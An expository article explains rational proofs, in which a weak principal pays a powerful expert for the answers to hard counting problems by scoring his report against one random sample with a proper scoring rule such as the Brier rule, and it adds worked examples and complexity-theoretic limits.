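# Paying a computationally powerful expert for answers to hard problems with proper scoring rules

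## The payment problem and the tools it needs

Rational proofs are payment schemes for buying the answer to a hard computational problem from someone who can solve it, when the buyer can neither solve it nor check the answer. Azar and Micali introduced them in *Rational Proofs* (2012). They combine two previously separate lines of work. Interactive proofs, from computer science, let a powerful but untrustworthy party convince a weak one that a statement is true. Proper scoring rules, from meteorology and statistics, are formulas for rewarding probabilistic forecasts.

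The buyer, or principal, has little computing power, which here means she can run only computations whose number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length ("polynomial time"), though she may toss coins. The expert has enough computing power to solve the problem and will say whatever brings him the highest payment on average. Computer scientists usually call the principal the verifier and the expert the prover, or call them Arthur and Merlin. The problem has one definite answer that doesn't depend on opinion or chance, but the principal can't compute it herself.

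MIT News' *Algorithmic incentives*, a university report on the work, uses a party as its example. The host wants a guest list that satisfies a logical formula: either Alice comes or both Bob and Carol do; David and Ernie come; and Alice does not. Five guests allow only 32 possible lists, and checking them all shows that only inviting everyone except Alice works, so the number of solutions is 1. Twenty guests allow 1,048,576 lists, and a hundred allow more than 10³⁰, which no computer will ever go through. Counting the assignments of true and false (here, of coming and staying at home) that satisfy a formula is known as #SAT, pronounced "sharp SAT".

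### Three senses of "checkable"

Suppose the host asks the expert for one guest list that works. He writes it down, and she checks it against the formula. The list is a short certificate, which may take enormous effort to find but takes almost none to check.

Now suppose she asks how many lists work. If the answer is 300, the expert could write out all 300, but that would not show her that there is no 301st. *Strong ETH Breaks With Merlin and Arthur* describes a written proof of such a count. For a formula with n variables, the proof's length and checking time are both about 2^(n/2), which is roughly a thousand steps for twenty guests and roughly 10¹⁵ for a hundred. This is far fewer steps than trying every list, but for a hundred guests it is still far more than the principal can carry out. She can, however, check the count in polynomial time through an interactive proof. She asks the expert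 random questions over many rounds, and an expert who defends a false count will almost certainly contradict himself before the end. So a count is checkable in this second sense, though the number of rounds grows with the formula.

The principal can run a test herself that takes much less computation. She tosses a coin for each guest, which gives her one random list, and checks whether it works. If 300 of the 1,048,576 lists work, hers will work with a probability of about 0.03 percent. One draw is almost useless for testing the expert's claim, because saying 301 instead of 300 changes the claimed probability by less than one millionth. She could draw more lists, but she would need about 300 million draws to reduce the typical error of her estimate to a single list, and that is about 300 times as many lists as there are. The random draw does give her a yes-or-no outcome, called the sample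 bit, whose probability depends only on the true count. Azar and Micali discovered that she can use this bit to set the expert's payment.

### What a fixed price buys

Azar and Micali open their paper with a story in which Merlin, tired of being poor, refuses to prove any more theorems for free, and King Arthur agrees to pay him one dollar for each new theorem. In the slides of their talk, they present this arrangement as a contract that pays one dollar for a correct proof and nothing for an incorrect one.

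This contract works when the answer comes with a short certificate. An expert who can find a working guest list earns a dollar for handing it over and nothing for a bad one, and the principal checks the list before she pays. But if no list works, the expert earns nothing whatever he does, so he has no reason to tell her that none exists.

A third price solves this problem. Chen, McCauley and Singh (2015), in *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers*, pay 1 for a proof that passes the check, 0 for one that fails, and 1/2 for the bare statement that the answer is no. Their setting has several experts and interactive proofs, but the same arithmetic works for certificates. If a working list exists, the expert earns 1 by producing it and only 1/2 by denying that it exists. If none exists, anything he produces will fail and earn 0, so he does best to say "none" and earn 1/2. The principal learns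 the truth in both cases, but in the second she has only a one-word answer with no evidence. She can rely on it only because an expert who could show the opposite would have earned twice as much by doing so.

The same prices work with an interactive proof in place of the certificate, if the principal is willing to go through the rounds of messages. They do not work for buying a count in a single message, because she would have to pay only for the right number, and she cannot tell which number is right.

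### Names for kinds of problem

Complexity theory sorts problems by how hard they are, and a handful of its classes mark out what payments can buy.

NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a polynomial-time computation can check. "Does any guest list work?" is one of them. #P contains the corresponding problems of counting the valid certificates. #SAT is in #P and is as hard as any problem there, because a polynomial-time computation can turn any problem in #P into one of counting a formula's solutions.

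PP contains questions of the form "do more than half of all cases have this property?", for example whether more than half of all guest lists work. Anyone who knows the exact count can answer such a question at once. Conversely, someone who can get answers to a series of these questions, each about a suitably altered formula, can find the exact count by halving the range of possible values each time. PP and #P are therefore about equally powerful as sources of help, although a PP answer is a single bit and a #P answer is a long number.

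The polynomial hierarchy classifies problems by how they alternate between "there is" and "for every". NP sits on its first level, with questions that need only one "there is". An example from higher up is whether there is a menu such that, for every set of guests who may turn up, everybody can eat something. Each further alternation adds a level. Most researchers believe that the levels are all different, but nobody has proved it. If two neighbouring levels were the same, all the levels above would equal them too, which complexity theorists call a collapse of the hierarchy. Results in this field often take the form "X is impossible unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses". This is weaker than a proof of impossibility, but most people who work on these questions find it nearly as convincing.

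Toda's theorem, from 1991, states that a polynomial-time computation can settle any question in the polynomial hierarchy if it may ask for the answer to a single counting problem. PSPACE, which is above all of these classes, contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. These are exactly the problems whose answers one expert can prove to a principal in an interactive proof with polynomially many rounds.

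### Payments without randomness

Under a fixed price, the payment depends only on whether the expert's answer passes or fails, and perhaps on whether the expert refuses to answer. A principal can do better by letting the payment vary with the answer itself.

Say that no guest list meets every condition in the formula, and the host would like the one that meets as many as possible. She offers one cent for each condition met. Counting the conditions that a given list meets is easy, so she can always work out what she owes, and the expert earns most by handing over the best list there is. She cannot check that it is the best, and here too she has no need to. (If several lists tie for first place, any of them will serve her equally well.)

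Azar and Micali show that payments of this kind, computed in polynomial time and without randomness, can buy answers to exactly the NP optimisation problems. These problems ask for the highest-valued solution that meets certain requirements, where the value of any given solution is easy to compute. The guest list example shows one direction of the claim, with the expert paid the value of the solution offered. The other direction follows almost by definition, because an expert facing any payment formula without randomness has to find the answer that pays most, and that is itself an optimisation problem.

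This limits what such payments can do, because optimisation problems of this kind are not much harder than NP. Someone who could get answers to NP questions could ask whether any answer pays at least 50 cents, then, depending on the reply, whether any pays at least 75 or at least 25, and so narrow down the maximum and the answer that attains it. If some deterministic payment could buy exact counts, NP questions would therefore be enough to compute counts. By Toda's theorem, counts are enough to solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, so the hierarchy would collapse almost to its bottom.

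So a principal who wants to pay for a count almost certainly has to toss coins. Azar and Micali stress that this is unusual, because most complexity theorists expect randomness to add nothing essential when a checker verifies ordinary written proofs. Under standard assumptions, the class of statements she can check with coin tosses is still NP. With payments, coin tosses let the principal go from optimisation problems to counting problems.

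### Scoring rules

If the payment depends on a random outcome, the principal needs a formula that calculates the amount from the expert's report and the outcome. Forecasters have had such formulas since the 1950s.

A scoring rule fixes a payment from the probabilities that somebody reported beforehand and the outcome that then occurred. Write D for the true distribution, so that D(ω) is the true probability of the outcome ω, and write S(D′, ω) for what a forecaster earns if he has reported the distribution D′ and ω occurs. The rule is strictly proper if, for every D and every D′ different from D,

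$$\sum_{\omega} D(\omega)\,S(D,\omega) \;>\; \sum_{\omega} D(\omega)\,S(D',\omega).$$

The left side is the average payment for reporting the truth, and the right side is the average payment for reporting anything else. If the left side is only guaranteed to be at least as large as the right, the rule is proper but not strictly proper. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives the example of a rule that pays 1 if the outcome the forecaster rated most probable occurs, and 0 otherwise. Under this rule, a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 60 percent expects the same payment for reporting 90 percent. This makes the rule unsuitable for a principal who wants an exact number, because the expert would be indifferent between the right answer and many wrong ones.

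Two strictly proper rules have become classics. The Brier rule, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is

$$S(D',\omega) = 2D'(\omega) - \sum_{x} D'(x)^2 + \text{constant}.$$

The logarithmic rule, which goes back to I. J. Good in 1952, is simply

$$S(D',\omega) = \log D'(\omega).$$

Azar and Micali write the Brier rule with the constant −1, which gives scores between −2 and 0. An expert is unlikely to work for payments that are never positive, so they add 2 when they use the rule to pay him. Adding a fixed sum to every payment, or multiplying every payment by the same positive number, doesn't change which report maximizes his expected payment.

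The slides give an example with two outcomes, Boston and New York, whose true probabilities are 60 and 40 percent. Suppose the outcomes are wins in a match between the two, and the forecaster knows these probabilities. The table shows what he earns under the Brier rule with the constant +1, and his average earnings under the logarithmic rule (with natural logarithms) and under a "linear" rule that pays him the probability he reported for the winner.

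| Reported chance of Boston | Brier, if Boston wins | Brier, if New York wins | Brier, average | Logarithmic, average | Linear, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 | −0.693 | 0.50 |
| 60% (true) | 1.68 | 1.28 | 1.52 | −0.673 | 0.52 |
| 80% | 1.92 | 0.72 | 1.44 | −0.778 | 0.56 |
| 100% | 2.00 | 0.00 | 1.20 | minus infinity | 0.60 |

Reporting the true 60 percent earns the most on average under the Brier and logarithmic rules. The linear rule rewards exaggeration, because a forecaster who thinks Boston is more likely to win does best on average by claiming certainty. Gneiting and Raftery use the linear rule to warn that an intuitively appealing rule may not be proper.

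With only two outcomes the Brier rule is easy to verify by hand. Let q be the true probability of one outcome and p the reported one. Some algebra brings the average payment into the form

$$2 - 2q(1-q) - 2(p-q)^2.$$

The first two terms do not depend on the report. The last is zero if p equals q and negative otherwise, so only a truthful report maximizes the expected payment. Misreporting lowers the expected payment by twice the square of the error. In the table, overstating Boston's chance by 20 percentage points lowers it by 2 × 0.04 = 0.08.

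The logarithmic rule has a drawback for a principal with a fixed budget. Its scores have no lower limit, as the last row of the table shows, so adding a constant cannot keep every payment above zero. An expert who reported a very small probability for something that then happened would owe her money, possibly a lot. Payments under the Brier rule stay between fixed bounds, which is why Azar and Micali chose it.

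Both rules are still in use. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, report that the forecasting site Good Judgment Open scores its participants by the Brier rule and that Metaculus, a similar site, uses the logarithmic rule. They credit Brier with the first attempt at a rule that forecasters could not game by reporting dishonestly, and John McCarthy with the first clear statement, in 1956, of what makes a rule proper. Sign conventions differ in the statistical literature. Waghmare and Ziegel, like most recent authors, treat a score as a penalty for the forecaster to minimise, while Gneiting and Raftery treat it as a reward, as the literature on rational proofs does.

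### From a distribution to a definite answer

Scoring rules were designed for forecasters, who know probabilities and whose forecasts can be compared with a later outcome. The expert in a rational proof instead knows, as Azar and Micali put it, "the deterministic answer to some hard computational problem". The number of guest lists that work is fixed once the formula is written down, and no later event will confirm it.

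Micali told MIT News that computer scientists think of valuable information as the output of a long computation, while economists think of it as a probability distribution that describes the state of the world. He said "it was very clear to me that both things had to converge". The principal can connect them by producing the missing event herself. She picks a guest list at random, and the probability that it works is the true count divided by the number of all lists. An expert who knows the count therefore knows the distribution of her sample bit, and she can use a strictly proper scoring rule to pay him for reporting it.

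Rational proofs take the expert's knowledge for granted, unlike research on how to test self-declared experts, which deals with the possibility that the expert knows nothing. Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2003 that an ignorant forecaster can, with some probability, pass any test that a knowledgeable forecaster passes. Azar and Micali avoid this problem by assuming that their expert has unlimited computing power, and they leave open whether a payment could separate an expert who can do the computation from one who cannot.

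Their definition runs as follows. Let f be the function that assigns to each problem x its correct answer f(x). A one-round rational proof for f is a payment R(x, y), which depends on the problem, on the answer y that the expert gives, and on coins that the principal tosses. It has to meet two conditions. The principal must be able to compute R(x, y) in time polynomial in the lengths of x and y. And for every problem x and every wrong answer y,

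$$E[R(x, f(x))] \;>\; E[R(x, y)],$$

where E stands for the average over the coin tosses. Payments may not fall below zero, and since the principal's budget is limited they may not exceed some constant. The expert speaks first and the principal tosses her coins afterwards, so he cannot fit his answer to the way they fall.

Under the definition, the principal never accepts or rejects an answer. An interactive proof has to ensure that false claims almost always fail, but a rational proof lets them through, and on a lucky toss a false claim may even earn more than the truth would have earned on the same toss. Azar told MIT News, "If you cheat, you get less money", which is true on average. The guarantee depends on the assumption that the expert can find the best-paid answer and wants to give it, however small its advantage. *Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility-Gap Guarantees* (2018)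 points out that honesty may earn the expert only a fraction of a cent more. The mathematics doesn't require money, though. Azar and Micali note that the expert could be any process that outputs whichever y gives R its highest average.

For yes-or-no questions, the definition changes slightly. The payment must have its highest average at exactly one report, and the principal must have a quick way to read the yes or no off that report. For example, to learn whether more than half of all guest lists work, the principal asks the expert how many work, pays him by a rule that is best for him at the true count, and then looks at whether his number is above half. This comparison doesn't check the count, so a false count could give a false verdict. Toda's theorem extends the method to the whole polynomial hierarchy. The principal works out which single count would settle her question, buys that count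 from the expert, and finishes the computation herself.

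## Buying an exact count with one random sample

In Azar and Micali's scheme for #SAT, the expert sends one number and the principal makes one random draw. For a formula with n variables, which has 2ⁿ possible assignments, the scheme has four steps.

1. The expert reports a whole number y between 0 and 2ⁿ as the count.
2. The principal tosses n coins, one for each variable, and evaluates the formula on the resulting assignment. The sample bit b is 1 if the formula comes out true and 0 if it comes out false.
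3. She reads the report as a forecast of b. An expert who claims y satisfying assignments is also claiming that b will be 1 with probability q = y/2ⁿ.
4. She pays him the Brier score of that forecast, with the constant +1:

$$
\text{payment} =
\begin{cases}
4q - 2q^2 & \text{if } b = 1,\\
2 - 2q^2 & \text{if } b = 0.
\end{cases}
$$

With two outcomes, the sum of squares in the Brier rule is q² + (1 − q)², which equals 1 − 2q + 2q². If b is 1, the expert gets 2q − (1 − 2q + 2q²) + 1, which simplifies to 4q − 2q². If b is 0, 2(1 − q) replaces the leading 2q, and the expert gets 2 − 2q². Both amounts lie between 0 and 2.

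The 2012 paper's numbered algorithm gives the scheme correctly, but in the displayed formula further down, Azar and Micali dropped the factor 2 in front of the reported probability. Without that factor the rule is no longer proper, and the expert would do best to report a number halfway between the true count and half of all assignments.

### What a wrong count costs the expert

Let p be the true fraction of satisfying assignments, so that b is 1 with probability p. (In the forecaster's formula the letters had the opposite roles. From here on p is the truth and q is the report.) The expert's average payment is

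$$
p\,(4q-2q^2) + (1-p)(2-2q^2) \;=\; 2 - 2p + 4pq - 2q^2 \;=\; 2 - 2p + 2p^2 - 2(q-p)^2 .
$$

Like the forecaster, the expert controls only the last term, so a misreport costs him exactly 2(q − p)² on average. If his count is off by k assignments, his expected loss is 2k²/4ⁿ, which is tiny for long formulas and small errors but never zero.

The same result follows from how the expert's expected payment changes with his report q. A slightly higher q raises the payment at a rate of 4(1 − q) if b is 1 and lowers it at a rate of 4q if b is 0. The expected payment therefore changes at a rate of 4(1 − q)p − 4q(1 − p) = 4(p − q), so the expert gains by raising his report when it is below the true value p and by lowering it when it is above p.

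### A formula with three variables

The formula (x₁ or x₂) and x₃ describes a guest list that must include Carol and at least one of Alice and Bob. Three of the eight possible lists work (Alice with Carol, Bob with Carol, and all three), so the true fraction p is 3/8. The table gives the expert's payments for five of the nine reports he could make.

| Reported count | Payment if the drawn list works | Payment if it does not | Average payment | Average loss |
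|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 64/32 | 40/32 | 9/32 |
| 2 | 28/32 | 60/32 | 48/32 | 1/32 |
| 3 (true) | 39/32 | 55/32 | 49/32 | 0 |
| 4 | 48/32 | 48/32 | 48/32 | 1/32 |
| 8 | 64/32 | 0 | 24/32 | 25/32 |

Suppose the expert says 4 instead of 3. If the random draw is one of the three lists out of eight that work, he earns 9/32 more than if he had told the truth, and if it is one of the other five, he earns 7/32 less. On average he loses 1/32, which is what the formula 2(q − p)² gives for an error of one eighth.

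The columns also show that if the expert saw the coins before he spoke, he would say 8 if the drawn list worked and 0 if it didn't. He would collect the full 2 either way, and the principal would learn nothing about the count.

### How she learns a count that she never checks

MIT News explains the scheme with a lottery. The host has 20 guests to choose from, which makes 1,048,576 possible lists. She draws one at random and sells a ticket that pays $1,048,576 if the list works. An expert who knows that 300 lists work values the ticket at exactly $300, so his bid gives her the count.

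The article adds that the details are more complicated, partly because a lone bidder has every reason to offer less than the ticket is worth. The host can fix this by drawing a price at random between zero and the full prize, and selling the expert the ticket at that price if it is no higher than his bid. If the ticket is worth $300, bidding $200 would make him miss the chance to buy it for $250, while bidding $500 might leave him paying $400 for it. Only a bid of $300 avoids both mistakes.

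This repaired lottery is the Brier rule in another form. If we scale the prize to 1 and call the bid q, the bidder's profit, averaged over the random price, is qb − q²/2. The Brier payment is four times that amount plus 2(1 − b), and the added term doesn't depend on his bid. Under the Brier rule the host never owes more than 2, whereas the lottery could cost her a million dollars.

In both versions, the principal's single draw gives almost no evidence about the count. But the expert knows the exact odds and, before the draw, chooses the report with the highest expected payment. The principal relies entirely on him to distinguish a count of 300 from 301.

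The principal can calculate the payment for whichever sample bit comes up, but not the average payment. If she could calculate the average, she wouldn't need an expert, because the average payment for a report of 0 is 2 − 2p, which would give her the true fraction p. Tossing coins lets her make a payment whose average she can't calculate. If she instead evaluated the formula on a fixed assignment, such as the one where everybody stays at home, the expert could do the same beforehand and report 0 or 2ⁿ accordingly. Some cleverer payment without coin tosses might conceivably work for counts, but by Azar and Micali's result on NP optimisation problems, it would make the polynomial hierarchy collapse.

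The expert's message contains only the answer. Azar and Micali call this a certificate of length zero and point out that he does no work beyond the counting itself. They also call the scheme a zero-knowledge proof in an informal sense, since the principal learns the count but not how the expert found it. That could suit an expert with a trade secret. In his doctoral thesis, *Super-Efficient Rational Proofs*, Azar (2014) imagines someone who has found a fast algorithm for a hard problem and would rather sell answers than give the algorithm away.

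### From formulas to every counting problem

A principal may want to count something other than the solutions of a formula. Suppose a host has three guest rooms for Alice, Bob and Carol, who can't stand each other, and wants to know how many ways she can give them separate rooms. The answer is 6, but with three hundred guests and a complicated list of enmities she could not work it out. She can turn the question into a formula with nine variables, one for each guest and room, such as "Alice sleeps in room 1". Its clauses require that everyone has exactly one room and that no two enemies share. Each permissible arrangement corresponds to exactly one satisfying assignment, so the formula also has 6 solutions, and she can buy that number from the expert.

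Azar and Micali use a more general translation, which they call a one-to-one reduction. Suppose a principal wants f(x) and has a working payment rule for another function g. She needs a quick way α to turn her problem x into a problem for g, and a quick way β to turn proposed answers for f into proposed answers for g, such that y is the right answer to x exactly when β(y) is the right answer to α(x). She then pays

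$$
R_f(x,y) = R_g(\alpha(x),\,\beta(y)).
$$

A wrong y translates into a wrong answer for g, which by assumption earns less on average than the right one. (The full definition also includes a third function, which translates answers back.) For problems in #P, known translations into #SAT preserve the number of solutions, so they can serve as α. The answer then needs no translation, and every problem in #P has a one-round rational proof.

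Translation does make the expert's loss from an error smaller. The rooms formula has 2⁹ = 512 assignments, so being off by one costs the expert 2/512², or 1/131,072. In their talk slides, Azar and Micali skip the formula and run the scheme on the original problem, where the principal draws a random candidate certificate and checks whether it is valid. For each of the three guests, she could toss two coins, letting three of the four results stand for the rooms and treating the fourth as invalid. Then 6 of the 64 candidates are valid, and the same error costs the expert 1/2048, 64 times as much.

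The method is also useful when counting is tedious rather than hard. Azar applies it to counting the 1s in a list of n bits. The expert reports the fraction of bits that are 1, and the principal looks at one randomly chosen bit and pays him by the same Brier rule. A host with ten thousand reply cards could learn the number of acceptances from an assistant by drawing one card at random, provided the assistant cares about very small differences in his pay.

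### Majority questions

A principal who only wants to know whether more than half of all guest lists work doesn't have to buy the exact count. Musatov and Potapov (2023), in *Structural Complexity of Rational Interactive Proofs*, describe a scheme in which the expert answers only yes or no. The principal draws one assignment and pays him 1 if his answer matches the sample bit and 0 otherwise. Saying yes earns him p on average and saying no earns him 1 − p, so he gives whichever answer earns more. For the three-variable formula, "no" earns 5/8 and "yes" earns 3/8. This is in effect the rule that pays a forecaster 1 when the outcome he rated most probable occurs. The rule is too coarse to elicit an exact count, but it is enough to determine whether more than half of the lists work.

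It fails if exactly half of the assignments satisfy the formula, because the expert then earns 1/2 for either answer and has no reason to choose the right one. The principal can prevent such ties by altering the formula before she asks. Akmal and Williams (2021), in *MAJORITY-3SAT (and Related Problems) in Polynomial Time*, add n new variables and one new clause requiring at least one of the new variables to be true. This slightly lowers the fraction of satisfying assignments. A three-variable formula with exactly 4 solutions out of 8 becomes a formula with 4 × 7 = 28 solutions out of 64, just under half. A formula that had 5 solutions now has 35, still over half. In the tied case, the expert now earns 36/64 for "no" and only 28/64 for "yes".

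Some majority questions can be answered without an expert. Deciding whether at least half of all assignments satisfy a formula is, in general, as hard as any problem in PP. But Akmal and Williams proved that if the formula is a list of clauses, each with at most some fixed number of variables, a computer can decide this in time proportional to the formula's length. The best earlier method took exponential time. Counting the satisfying assignments exactly remains as hard as any problem in #P, even if every clause has only two variables.

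Small changes can make the easy cases hard. Deciding whether *more* than half of the assignments work is NP-complete (as hard as anything in NP) once clauses may have four variables. Adding a single clause of unlimited length makes even the "at least half" question as hard as the general one. The clause that prevents ties is of this kind, so a principal who adds it may turn a question she could have answered alone into one she has to pay for.

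### The polynomial hierarchy

By Toda's theorem, a single count is enough to answer any question in the polynomial hierarchy, but nobody knows whether a single majority question is enough. Toda's proof also shows why the count has to be exact.

Toda's proof first converts the host's question about a menu that suits whichever guests turn up into a large family of formulas, one for each possible result of a series of coin tosses. Most of these formulas have an odd number of solutions if the answer is yes, and an even number if it is no. The proof then alters every formula so that an even count becomes a multiple of some large power of two and an odd count becomes one less than such a multiple. Finally, it joins the formulas into one, whose number of solutions is the sum of theirs.

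The last binary digits of that sum give the number of odd members. Suppose the family has eight members, the power of two is 16, and the big formula's count leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 16. The count is then 6 short of a multiple of 16, so six of the eight members are odd, and the answer to the host's question is yes.

An estimate accurate to within one percent would be worthless to the principal, because the verdict depends on the count's last digits. She therefore needs a strictly proper rule, under which even an error of one lowers the expert's expected payment.

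### How long the message has to be

The number of solutions of a formula with n variables has up to n + 1 binary digits. Akmal and Williams describe majority questions as concerning the most significant digits of this number and parity questions (is the count odd or even?) as concerning its last digit. For a majority question, one bit from the expert is enough. Musatov and Potapov asked what else a principal can buy in one round with a short message.

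They found that the questions one can pay an expert to answer with a message of logarithmic length, meaning at most a fixed multiple of log n bits, are exactly those in PP. One bit is already enough for those, so the extra bits add nothing. Their proof shows how somebody who can get answers to majority questions could do without the expert. The number of messages of this length grows no faster than a power of n. For a hundred variables and a message of 20 bits, there are about a million. That person can therefore compare them all to find the one that would pay the expert the most.

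To make two messages comparable, Musatov and Potapov first replace every payment by an all-or-nothing one. Where the principal would have paid 0.7, she now pays 1 with a probability of 70 percent, which leaves the average unchanged. Then they simulate one payment for each of the two messages. If one message earns 1 and the other 0, the winner gets the vote, and if they earn the same, a coin decides. When the messages' average payments are E₀ and E₁, the second one gets the vote with probability

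$$
\frac12 + \frac{E_1 - E_0}{2},
$$

which is above one half exactly when it pays better. Which of two messages pays better is thus a majority question. Comparing every pair gives the best-paid message, and from that the principal's verdict follows. This takes many majority questions, but Fortnow and Reingold proved in 1996 that a polynomial number of them, all fixed in advance, can do no more than a single one.

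If a short message could settle every question in the polynomial hierarchy, the whole hierarchy would lie inside PP, which nobody has proved. It is also open whether PP contains everything that one round of payment can settle. If it doesn't, the long messages in Azar and Micali's scheme can settle questions outside PP.

The principal can find out whether a count is odd by buying all n + 1 digits and looking at the last. Musatov and Potapov show that she can't do much better, even though she wants only one bit, as long as she treats the formula as a black box that only supplies sample bits that are 1 with probability p. Even if she can draw many sample bits and use any payment rule she can compute in polynomial time, the expert's message must grow in proportion to n.

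Each message the expert could send has a curve showing its average payment as a function of the true fraction p. If the principal uses d sample bits, every curve is a polynomial of degree at most d, so two different curves can cross at most d times. As the true count goes from 0 to 2ⁿ, the right verdict switches between even and odd at every step, so the best-paid message must change too, and two curves must cross at each change. A small set of messages has too few pairs of curves to produce 2ⁿ crossings. For a hundred variables and a million sample bits, the expert would need a message of at least 40 bits. A majority question requires only one switch, at one half, so two curves are enough.

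Musatov and Potapov state the theorem for messages shorter than αn bits, where α is any constant below 1, but their proof assumes that α is below 1/2. The proof therefore rules out only messages up to about half as long as the full count, which is enough to show that the necessary length is linear in n.

The theorem doesn't cover a principal who exploits the formula's structure. No one knows whether she could buy the parity of the count with a message of logarithmic length. A proof that she can't would also show that the class of parity questions differs from PP.

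## What it costs to evaluate the scoring rule

In the count scheme, the principal can compute the payment with a few multiplications. A sample bit has only two outcomes, so the sum of squares in the Brier rule has only two terms. Azar and Micali note that this sum is generally hard to compute when there are many possible outcomes.

There can be many possible outcomes when the principal wants to know more than a count. Suppose that every evening for a week, each of twenty guests accepts or declines an invitation anew, with fixed odds that depend on who accepted the evening before. The host can simulate the week with coin flips and see which guest list results. To compute the probability of a particular final list, however, she would have to sum over all the ways the earlier evenings could go. An expert may know these probabilities, and the host can score him using the list from her simulation.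 But to apply the Brier rule, she must add more than a million squares, one for each possible list.

*The Query Complexity of Scoring Rules* (Azar and Micali, 2014) studies this problem in general. Its examples are an election decided in n provinces, which has 2ⁿ possible results, and a race with n contestants, which has n! finishing orders. Azar and Micali also consider how an expert could deliver a report that is too long to write out. He could send a program that computes the probability of any outcome on request, or a Bayesian network, which specifies a large distribution by how each variable depends on a few others. Or he could send a Merkle commitment, a code of perhaps 500 bits computed from the full list of probabilities. When the principal later asks for one of the probabilities, the expert sends it with a longer code that lets the principal check it against the commitment. Passing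 off a false value would take more than about 10⁵⁰ steps of computation, so the commitment binds any real expert, but not the expert with unlimited computing power allowed in the theory of rational proofs.

With these methods, sending the report takes little effort. The remaining burden is the number of look-ups, which is the number of reported probabilities the principal has to read before she can pay.

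### Bounded payments need many look-ups

The Brier rule takes one look-up for every possible outcome. The logarithmic rule takes only one, for the outcome that occurred, but its payments have no lower limit. If there are three or more outcomes, no strictly proper rule has bounded payments and needs only one look-up. By the McCarthy–Savage lemma, every strictly proper rule that depends only on the probability reported for the actual outcome has the form a + b ln D′(ω), with b > 0.

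Azar and Micali sketch a proof that the payment must be logarithmic if it depends only on the probability reported for the outcome that occurs. Let g(x) be the payment when that probability is x, and suppose the expert reports the true distribution D. Reported probabilities add up to one, so he can raise one only by lowering another. If he shifts a small amount of probability from outcome A to outcome B, his average payment rises by D(B)·g′(D(B)) per unit shifted and falls by D(A)·g′(D(A)). For the truth to be his best report, these two amounts must be equal for every pair of outcomes and every distribution. So x·g′(x) must equal the same constant b for all x, which makes g logarithmic.

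With two outcomes, the condition only requires x·g′(x) to have the same value at x and 1 − x. The Brier payment in the count scheme is 4x − 2x², where x is the probability reported for the observed value of the sample bit. This gives x·g′(x) = 4x(1 − x), which stays the same when x and 1 − x are swapped. The count scheme can therefore combine bounded payments with a single look-up.

The lemma might not have covered rules that use two look-ups, or ten. Azar and Micali's 2012 paper makes two claims about such rules, without proving either. The first is that all known strictly proper rules with bounded payments need more than a quarter as many look-ups as there are outcomes. The second is that if the principal can look up cumulative probabilities (the chance that the outcome is at most some value), a bounded rule can work with a number of look-ups proportional to the logarithm of the number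 of outcomes. The 2014 paper proves a stronger version of the first claim, which covers every rule that uses no randomness, known or not, but it does not prove the second.

The proof of the first claim uses a fact about graphs, which an example with twelve outcomes illustrates. Suppose that for each outcome the principal looks up three probabilities, the outcome's own and those of two others. If we draw a line between two outcomes whenever the payment for either involves the other's probability, there are at most 24 lines. Twelve outcomes form 66 pairs, so at least 42 pairs have no line between them. By a theorem of Mantel and Turán, any collection of more than 36 pairs among twelve outcomes includes three outcomes that are all paired with one another. So there are three outcomes whose payments do not involve one another's probabilities.

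When a report divides all the probability among these three outcomes, every look-up outside them returns zero, so each payment depends only on the probability reported for the actual outcome. By the lemma, the rule must be logarithmic on such reports, and its payments have no lower limit.

With twenty guests, the theorem means a bounded rule without randomness needs more than 262,144 look-ups. Azar and Micali think the true minimum is probably higher. Under their definition, the outcome alone determines which probabilities the principal reads, so the theorem doesn't cover a principal who chooses her second look-up after seeing the result of the first.

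One way around the theorem is a rule found by Dawid, Lauritzen and Parry. It would take about 40 look-ups for the twenty guests and never pays a negative amount, but it is strictly proper only if every outcome has some chance of occurring. The principal could try to ensure this by adding a tiny probability to every outcome and rescaling. With very many outcomes, however, these additions can change the report drastically. Suppose the outcomes are the numbers from 1 to 2⁵⁰ and the expert is certain the outcome is 1. If the principal adds only 2⁻⁵⁰ to each probability, the additions sum to 1, as much as the original report, and after rescaling the mean of the distribution rises from 1 to about 280 trillion.

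The second way is to spread the computation over many reports. In a market scoring rule, experts revise a shared forecast one after another, and each receives the difference between the new forecast's score and the previous one's. If a revision changes only two probabilities, the principal can update the sum of squares with four look-ups. She still has to compute the full sum for the first forecast, and again if a later expert changes every probability.

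### Estimating the sum from a single draw

The theorem doesn't apply if the principal may toss coins. Azar and Micali give a rule with two look-ups. After she has observed the outcome ω, she picks another outcome α at random, with equal chances for all m possible outcomes (α may turn out to be the same as ω). She then pays

$$
1 + \frac{2}{m}\,D'(\omega) - D'(\alpha)^2 .
$$

On average, the last term is the sum of all the squares divided by m. The average payment is therefore the Brier score divided by m, plus a constant, so the rule is still strictly proper. Every payment lies between 0 and 1 + 2/m. But a false report costs the expert only 1/m as much as under the Brier rule, or about a millionth as much for the twenty guests.

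In his thesis, Azar avoids this loss by drawing the second outcome from the expert's report. If the expert has said that some outcome has a probability of 30 percent, the principal draws it with a probability of 30 percent. Calling the drawn outcome y, she pays

$$
2D'(\omega) - D'(y) + 1 .
$$

She draws each y with probability D′(y), so the average of D′(y) equals the sum of squares in the Brier rule. The expert's average payment and his average loss from any misreport are therefore the same as under the Brier rule with the constant +1.

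Azar uses this rule only for sample bits, where it lets a principal with logarithmic running time avoid squaring a number. He doesn't discuss larger sets of outcomes, but the averaging argument holds for any number of outcomes. The payment ranges from 0 to nearly 3. It is 0 if the expert was certain of y and something else occurred. It is close to 3 if the expert was almost certain of the outcome that occurred and the principal draws one that the expert thought very unlikely.

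When the set of outcomes is large, the principal needs a way to sample outcomes from the expert's reported distribution. She can do this with a Bayesian network by sampling one variable after another, but with a Merkle commitment she can only look up the probabilities of outcomes she chooses. She can't ask the expert to sample for her, because he would always return an outcome to which he had assigned a tiny probability.

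### Reports that don't add up to one

An expert who answers one look-up at a time could claim a probability of 1 for every outcome, and a principal who reads only one or two values couldn't tell. This can't happen in the count scheme, because the expert sends only q and the principal computes 1 − q herself.

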